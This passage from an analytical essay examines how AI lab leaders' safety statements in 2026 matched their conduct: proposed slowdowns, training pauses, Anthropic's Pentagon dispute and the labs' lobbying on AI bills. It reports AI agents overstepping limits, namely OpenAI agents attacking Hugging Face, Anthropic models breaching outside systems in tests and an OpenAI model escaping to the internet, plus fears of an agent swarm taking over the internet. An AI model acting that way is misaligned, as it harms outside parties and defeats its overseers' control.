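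A leader who promises to slow down if rivals do gives up nothing until those rivals slow down. The promise still suggests that the leader takes the danger seriously, unless their lab is ahead and a slowdown would preserve its lead.

*Pacing the Frontier*, lab employees' petition for an international mechanism to slow AI development, followed in July. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". His colleague Alex Zhao warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the petition, which says that no lab can slow down alone. A lab that doesn't slow down can also use that claim as its best excuse.

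On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a coordinated swarm, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to show the faults that researchers now need to study.

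His plan had three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, as the other two depended on other labs and governments.

Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, so the proposal had changed between January and September from a pause to slower progress. A lab can promise slower progress more easily than a pause. But slower progress is harder to check, because outsiders would need to know how fast the lab would otherwise have gone, whereas they could in principle find out whether it had stopped training.

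### Rivals' answers

Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reports that Altman replied the same day, agreeing and saying OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Two days later he wrote that progress should be slower than it could be but should not stop. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* ("We could lose control of AI if the race outpaces safety", 2026) reports that he wanted government support mainly for international coordination and thought companies should first do what they could on their own. Taking that position made it harder for him to use his rivals as a reason to do nothing.

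Musk and Hassabis were vaguer, and Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's whole plan. Musk proposed no policy in his reply, and his company xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development.

Competing labs that agree to slow down together might be forming an illegal cartel, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* ("OpenAI and Anthropic propose slowing AI development"). The legal risk is a good reason not to sign a private pact, but it doesn't stop a lab from slowing down by itself.

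The government brought the rivals together on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei credits it with advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But it is voluntary and, as Gan noted, sets no limit on speed. No Chinese lab signed it. The signatories included most of the American rivals whose restraint the others said they were waiting for, but none used the accord to promise to slow down if the rest did.

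### Pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic had already interrupted some of their work by then. Most of these pauses came after something had gone wrong.

| Lab and month | What stopped | What prompted it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models meant for release | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
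| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training environments | Its models' breaches of outside systems during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model's unauthorised access to the internet | Until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

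OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence") reports that in September an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

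After an incident, the risk of lawsuits gives even an unworried leader a reason to stop, so these pauses reveal little about what Altman or Amodei believes. The September pause is somewhat better evidence because OpenAI stopped other work on its most capable models as well as the run in which the agent had escaped. A leader who cared only about speed might have risked continuing the other runs.

OpenAI and Anthropic soon released new models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out six days after the company restarted its largest training run, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's essay. Anthropic released two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. These releases don't prove hypocrisy, since Opus 5.5, for example, would have been nearly finished when Amodei wrote his essay. Anthropic's commitment to spend about $900 billion on computing is harder to reconcile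 with a long slowdown.

After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, and about 80 percent of the gain probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Amodei publicly called for slower progress less than halfway through METR's review, which lasted from 12 August to 29 October.

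### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei announced a different kind of pause in his second essay, on 30 November. Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no incident or specific concern had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

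He called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. If Anthropic's models really are improving twice as fast as a year ago, six weeks without any progress would now lose the company as much progress as twelve weeks would have then.

While pretraining was delayed, Anthropic continued smaller-scale research and development, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) ("Anthropic delays pretraining of its next AI model by over six weeks; CEO proposes five principles for regulation"). Amodei expects that research to make up for some of the delay, though far from all of it, UA.News reports. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models.

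Some of the work done during the delay could outlast it. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) ("I really hope Google crushes them") reports that Anthropic began requiring its most sensitive models to run on tightly restricted computing clusters, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security. The article says Anthropic also began checking how any important new algorithm affects alignment, and how easily people can monitor a model, before using it in training. This check could slow progress well after January, because an algorithm that makes a model stronger but harder to monitor might now have to wait.

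It is uncertain how much of the delay was a sacrifice. A training run can slip because chips arrive late or data isn't ready, and Anthropic was short of computing power in 2026. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. One useful piece of evidence is that Anthropic decided on the delay before it sold its shares, when the news could still have put buyers off. Its prospectus disclosed on 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

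Anthropic had reason to worry about security before its November delay. In April, according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, though the group didn't steal the weights. In September, Amodei urged every lab to act as though the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. But no court, customer or regulator was waiting for Anthropic to fix a particular failure in November, so this delay is better evidence of a leader's priorities than the earlier ones.

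### A two-week wait before building the successor

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier before its researchers use the model for work meant to make future models more capable. During the wait, they may still use it for safety and security research if Anthropic considers it safe enough for internal use.

The wait would keep a new model from building its successor as soon as its own training ends, which is the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, and would give people some time to study the model first. Amodei compares such waits to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction, and he wants Congress to require waits of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

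For now, the rule probably slows Anthropic down only a little. Its researchers can keep using the previous model during the two-week wait, so they go without only the new model's improvements. The wait would slow them down more if each new model sped up research much more than the last, which is also when the wait would matter most for safety.

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research, and that Amodei's essay doesn't say anyone will check. Much research could count as either safety or capability research. A better method for finding a model's mistakes, for instance, can make it both safer and more capable. Embedded evaluators could help. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. METR's review shows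 that Anthropic will let outsiders in, although the company redacted from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### OpenAI's answer on the same day

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which society could relax as safety methods improve. They also proposed requiring labs to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

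OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Lower scores are better, so a capability limit would be a score that no lab may go below. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures on 22 November. On a logarithmic scale, they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. He suggested that labs agree not to pass a set level until they have better ways of monitoring what models do.

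A shared measure could make a conditional promise more useful, because labs in Fudenberg and Koh's models restrain themselves more readily when they can see whether rivals have stopped. But Pachocki concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's numbers. A lab could also stay within the limit while making its models more capable in ways the measure doesn't capture.

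The statement announced no new pause and gave no threshold or date. It cited the September pause, which OpenAI said had come "at a real competitive cost", as an example of a decision made without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) links that pause to the model that had evaded OpenAI's security. On 30 November, both companies said they had lost something by being cautious, but only OpenAI's example involved an incident.

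Altman admitted that it was odd for him to argue for limits on AI. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that he loves technological acceleration, "but I love people more". He may be sincere, but it's hard to say whether his beliefs changed OpenAI's conduct or whether the year's incidents changed both.

### Google's Neon

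Google kept releasing models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the release date of Gemini 4 Neon. Google says Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents, which are among the products Anthropic depends on most. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the first reason Amodei gives for slowing down.

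There is little sign so far that Neon won customers from Anthropic. InfoQ quotes one irritated customer who, after news of the delay, called Neon fun and hoped Google would crush Anthropic, but this is only one person's reaction. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay. That suggests investors didn't expect customers to leave, though MSCI was also adding the company to its stock indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy.

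November was too early to see how much the delay would hurt Anthropic, because the company would have needed months to train and test a new model before customers could use it. UA.News cites Yahoo Finance's estimate that if the delay runs past January, its effects may appear in the second half of 2027.

### Whose conduct changed

Amodei and Altman changed what their labs did before any common rule existed, but only Amodei can point to a training delay that wasn't prompted by an incident. Musk agreed with Amodei but announced no comparable step. Hassabis agreed too, but he had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive, and Google's releases continued. Zuckerberg disagreed, yet says Meta held back Muse for months. A leader's agreement that the industry should slow down was therefore a poor predictor of whether his lab did.

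Leaders in the same race made different choices, which is some evidence that they matter. But the labs weren't in the same position. Anthropic was at or near the front, while Google had fallen behind schedule. As in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a lead can let a lab pause without falling behind, whatever its leader believes. Amodei went further than his company's June condition required by delaying when no rival had verifiably paused, but the delay was short enough that Anthropic could hope to keep its place.

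### The critics and their answers

Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings tend to come close to a product launch or a sale of shares, but concedes that it can't prove anyone timed them. A company that releases models every few weeks and often raises money will publish almost any warning close to one or the other. The November essay also came after the listing, so it can't have helped sell those shares, though it could affect the price of stock the founders still own.

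Another suspicion is that the labs want to slow down to save money. According to UA.News, Reed Albergotti of Semafor argues that each new model costs far more than the last, so investors could more easily see a path to profit if spending slowed. This is a plausible motive for wanting every lab to slow down, but it explains a solo delay less well, because Anthropic must pay for much of its computing power whether or not it trains a model, and rivals can use the time to catch up.

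Other critics think the delay is too short to matter. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June and probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months. Tech Trenches considers the six-week delay small by comparison. It is even shorter compared with the extra "year or two" that Amodei says could greatly reduce the danger. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate, and says the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. Amodei partly agrees about voluntary action, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He presents the delay and the 14-day wait as first steps towards a law.

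Many critics see that law as the real problem. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says the big labs would write the rules and shut out the companies behind them. He also complains that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not the officials who would control it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says Anthropic's draft legislation would burden small companies as well as frontier labs. Amodei denies this.

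The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is how companies capture their regulators. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, and that business loses influence as an issue becomes politically important. AI regulation is now debated openly, and much of the public distrusts the industry. If he is right, Anthropic is less likely to get exactly the law it wants, but a company can seek protection from rivals without being sure of getting it.

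## One Pentagon demand and the labs' different answers

Amodei and Altman decided for themselves when to slow down and for how long, but in early 2026 the Pentagon forced a choice on them. It told AI companies to accept contracts that let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two limits, while OpenAI, Google and xAI signed. The labs faced much the same demand within a few months, so the dispute is a good test of whether leaders act differently under the same pressure.

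### What the Pentagon asked for

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't directly see how the military used Claude.

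In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to other labs too.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore still allow some of the surveillance he wanted to prevent. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person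 involved, mainly because current models are too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them.

According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about how to use Claude than about who should decide. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military can't plan with confidence if a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. This objection is serious because nobody elected Amodei, but a supplier can decline a sale, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company.

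### The refusal and the punishment

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept, or he would designate Anthropic a *supply chain risk*. That label lets the military exclude a supplier, and the government had previously used it only for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. The Pentagon sent new wording, but Anthropic said it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026). Amodei published his refusal on the 26th.

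The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

The two sides kept negotiating even then. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Amodei by email, "I think we are very close here". A small change of wording might have ended the dispute, so Anthropic may have been closer to the labs that signed than the public quarrel made it seem.

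Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, and she blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott. She noted that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The judges held, two to one, that this law covers a supplier whose product might fail the military, even if the supplier means no harm. The dissenting judge thought it required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

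The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the Washington majority attributed the action to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. If Lin is right, Anthropic might have kept its limits quietly and lost only one customer. If the majority is right, the limits themselves caused the heavier losses. Either way, Amodei knew the risk, because Hegseth had threatened the designation two days before Amodei published his refusal.

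Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. For now, the Pentagon can still order contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work.

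Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions much broader than the two in the court record. The same article cites CNBC's report that the military had used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

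### What the other labs signed

xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February, days before Anthropic's deadline, Axios reported. OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day of Trump's ban. Google followed in April with a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Information.

| Lab | Date in 2026 | Permitted use | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
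|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused 26 February | Most military and intelligence work | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if legal | No fully autonomous weapons with current models |
| xAI | February | All lawful uses | No extra limit reported | No extra limit reported |
| OpenAI | 27 February, amended 2 March | "All lawful purposes" | No deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | AI may not direct weapons alone where law or policy requires human control |
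| Google | April | "Any lawful government purpose" | Not intended for mass surveillance without human oversight | Not intended for use without human oversight |

The Information also reported that Google's agreement gives the company no right to veto lawful government decisions. If so, the agreement's wording on surveillance and weapons is closer to a statement of intent than to Anthropic's limits.

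OpenAI's terms are harder to judge. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claims the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also says its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

The published wording of OpenAI's contract is weaker on weapons than Anthropic's. It bars the AI from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could later require less human control. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to today's rules, but the published clause gives a date only for the directive on testing autonomous weapons, not for the policies on human control.

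On 2 March, three days after its first agreement, OpenAI moved close to Anthropic's position on surveillance. An amendment bars deliberate monitoring of Americans, including with personal data that the government buys, which was the example Amodei had used on 26 February. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the original deal. The amendment is the best evidence in this dispute for Amodei's "race to the top", since public pressure after one lab's refusal seems to have improved a rival's terms. OpenAI, however, says the Pentagon had shared its commitment all along.

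OpenAI may also be better able to enforce its limits. It runs its models in the cloud, checks their use with its own classifiers, and has security-cleared staff working alongside the military. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on the device itself, which its agreement doesn't allow. But Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater", according to an internal memo described in the California order. Monitoring could catch a breach of the contract, but it wouldn't give OpenAI grounds to object to a use that the contract permits.

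### What Anthropic lost and gained

The military agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. But Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the designation's full restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that meant $3 billion, the loss would have equalled about two thirds of its 2025 revenue, but only about two weeks' revenue at October's annual rate of $81 billion. The refusal therefore looked much more expensive when Amodei made it than when Anthropic sold its shares.

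These estimates came from a company seeking a court's protection, and the restrictions were never fully in force for long. On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court. Government lawyers also conceded that the designation under the first law didn't stop defence contractors from using Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Still, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

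A lab's public warnings about AI can help it recruit engineers, but they can also help its opponents in court. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a group supporting the Pentagon cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier AI.

The refusal drew some consumer attention to Anthropic, and Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. But free downloads bring in little money, and Anthropic's sales were already growing quickly, so the refusal's effect on revenue is unclear.

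According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic, filing a brief in their personal capacities. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon. Such sympathy might have made recruiting easier for Anthropic, but it doesn't show that Anthropic hired any of its rivals' engineers.

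### Limits that all four labs loosened

The labs were closer on military use than the dispute over two limits makes them look. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies. In June, Anthropic made exceptions to its policy so that selected government agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. In November, Meta opened its Llama models to American national security agencies and their contractors, although its ordinary terms banned military use. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

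All four labs had moved in the same direction within about thirteen months. Hassabis, who had signed the extinction statement, co-wrote Google's announcement. Competition for government work probably contributed, and each change made the next easier to defend.

Amodei's values may have pushed Anthropic the same way. He writes that using AI to defend democracies against autocracies is of "existential importance". He also says that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, and that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If so, his belief in defending democracy led him both to work with the military and to refuse uses he thought would make a democracy less free.

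### Did Amodei's values make the difference?

Anthropic's refusal is the clearest candidate so far for a costly difference between labs. It refused despite a specific threat and while its rivals were accepting similar terms, so imitation can't explain the decision. Profit is a weak explanation too, because in February nobody could know that the courts would soften the punishment or that revenue would grow so fast.

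Anthropic could give up the contract more easily because most of its revenue came from private businesses. But OpenAI had a military contract with the same $200 million ceiling and earned more than Anthropic in 2025, so refusing would have cost it an even smaller share of its revenue. Selling to businesses also left Anthropic more exposed to Hegseth's boycott, because many large companies work for the military. One of them is Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing power. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have forced Amazon to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

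Politics is a stronger rival explanation. Amodei told staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company hadn't supported Trump and had backed AI regulation. OpenAI said it didn't know why Anthropic couldn't reach the same deal. Officials may have offered a friendlier company better terms, or Anthropic may have distrusted wording it would have accepted from another government. In either case, the labs would have faced different choices even though the Pentagon's demand was the same.

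Leaders' fear of catastrophe doesn't predict how their labs answered. Altman, Hassabis and Musk have all warned about AI, and their companies signed. Amodei differed from them in his more specific worry about governments using AI against their own citizens. He had called for "bright red lines" against such use in his January essay, before Hegseth's ultimatum. A leader's values can therefore affect a lab's conduct without making the lab more careful about losing control of AI.

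Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on the day Amodei met Hegseth, arguing that one lab's restraint achieves little. The same argument applied to its limits on military use, since the Pentagon could buy from OpenAI instead, but Anthropic kept those limits. One likely reason is that a lab can lose a customer and still train its next model, whereas a lab that pauses for a long time could lose its place at the frontier.

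## Which AI bills the labs backed, fought and paid to influence

Unlike Anthropic's limits on military use, a safety law would bind Anthropic's rivals too. Yet in 2024 OpenAI and Google both opposed the first major American bill aimed at AI catastrophes, although Altman and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement the year before. By late 2026 OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules, while Anthropic was defending a draft bill that many safety advocates considered too weak.

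The table sorts the labs by their letters, signatures and public statements on the main measures.

| Measure | What it required | In favour | Against, or seeking something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety plans, a way to shut models down and yearly outside audits for the most expensive models | Anthropic, cautiously and after amendments; Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, US Congress, 2025 | States to stop enforcing their own AI rules | Google and Meta, through lobbyists, according to the Financial Times | Anthropic |
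| Code of practice for general-purpose AI, European Union, 2025 | Documentation, a copyright policy and, for the most capable models, risk management | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed; xAI signed only the safety chapter | Meta refused to sign |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Anthropic | OpenAI wanted federal or European commitments to count as compliance |
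| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Anthropic and OpenAI, by the time the governor signed it | Investors and executives behind the political group Leading the Future |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Transparency from frontier developers | Anthropic | |

### The fight over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent *critical harms*, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that caused at least $500 million in damage.

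In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the legislature that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. It objected mainly to *pre-harm enforcement*, which would have let California sue a developer over poor precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state should let labs experiment and hold them responsible if a catastrophe followed. Under its proposal, courts would treat the quality of a lab's safety plan as evidence of whether the lab had taken reasonable care. The state could still act early if a lab had no plan, lied about its plan or posed an imminent danger. Anthropic also wanted to remove a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division, a rule on uniform pricing, and a requirement that cloud companies identify customers buying large amounts of computing power.

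Lawmakers accepted much of this in August. They dropped the new division, giving some of its work to a smaller board, and limited the state's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. They also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take reasonable care. They kept the rule for cloud companies. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Amodei stopped short of fully endorsing the bill. He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this".

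OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. It said that Washington, not the states, should regulate frontier AI because the risks concerned national security, and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving away. OpenAI's argument for federal rules would have been more convincing if it had been pressing for a comparable federal law, but the federal bills it endorsed that summer mainly supported research, education and a government institute for testing AI.

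Google objected that some requirements were not technically feasible and could punish developers who had acted responsibly. Meta argued that the bill relied on standards that didn't exist. It also argued that the bill would endanger the open models that small businesses use, because a developer could be liable for what others did with its model. The objection about open models follows from Meta's business at the time as much as from Zuckerberg's doubts about catastrophe.

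Musk said California should probably pass SB 1047, although it would have covered xAI. xAI was then behind OpenAI and Google, so a law that slowed the whole field might have helped it, but his support was also consistent with his warnings about AI. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

Anthropic's amendments can be read in two ways. Its argument for flexibility was reasonable because tests for dangerous abilities were still crude. But the changes also made the law less of a threat to Anthropic. Liability after the fact is a weak deterrent for the disasters Amodei fears most, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

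### From opposition to asking for rules

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the requirement to publish safety plans but dropped most of the provisions the labs had fought. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed.

Anthropic took a bigger risk by opposing a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* that the company was urging members of Congress to vote against the ban, and that White House staff had come to see it as an obstacle. Amodei then argued in The New York Times that without a federal plan, the ban would leave the country with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. Many others also opposed the ban, but none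 of Anthropic's main rivals campaigned against it in the same way, and Anthropic gained nothing obvious by angering the administration.

That March, by contrast, OpenAI had offered to cooperate with the federal government in return for regulatory relief, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026).

By June 2026, Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder. On 9 September, OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters.

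OpenAI still had the same chief executive as in 2024, so his long-standing beliefs can't explain the change by themselves. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and voters and lawmakers had grown more hostile to the industry. The states were also becoming a bigger threat to OpenAI than a federal regulator might be. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that by October, eight states that were suing the company had asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI had, however, preferred national rules to state ones all along.

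### Lobbying in Washington

Anthropic first registered to lobby Congress in 2023. It spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, while Meta spent $5.1 million and Google $3 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, while OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million (Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*, citing the Financial Times).

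Anthropic and OpenAI both set quarterly records for lobbying spending between July and September. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and Nvidia $2.15 million. Nvidia uses a different accounting method, so its figure isn't strictly comparable. Older technology companies spend at least as much without attracting notice. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter and Microsoft at least $2 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

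These sums are tiny for the companies. At October's rate of sales, Anthropic took in as much in about 40 minutes as it disclosed spending on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

A company that lists a bill in its filings also doesn't have to say whether it supports or opposes each provision, as Exame points out. Some of the topics clearly involve commercial interests. Anthropic lobbied on export controls, which would hold back Chinese rivals, and on who should pay for data centres' electricity. In California it spent at least $90,000 in a year on policies that favour building data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). OpenAI lobbied for protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. A joint slowdown might require that protection, but it could also be useful to any group of large companies.

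### Money for elections

The AI industry spent far more on politics through *super PACs*, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, their executives and their investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and related groups by late September.

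| Network | Money from AI labs, their leaders and investors | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | $40 million from Anthropic to its nonprofit arm; $1 million from Amodei; $2.15 million from Anthropic staff in one quarter | Stricter AI rules |
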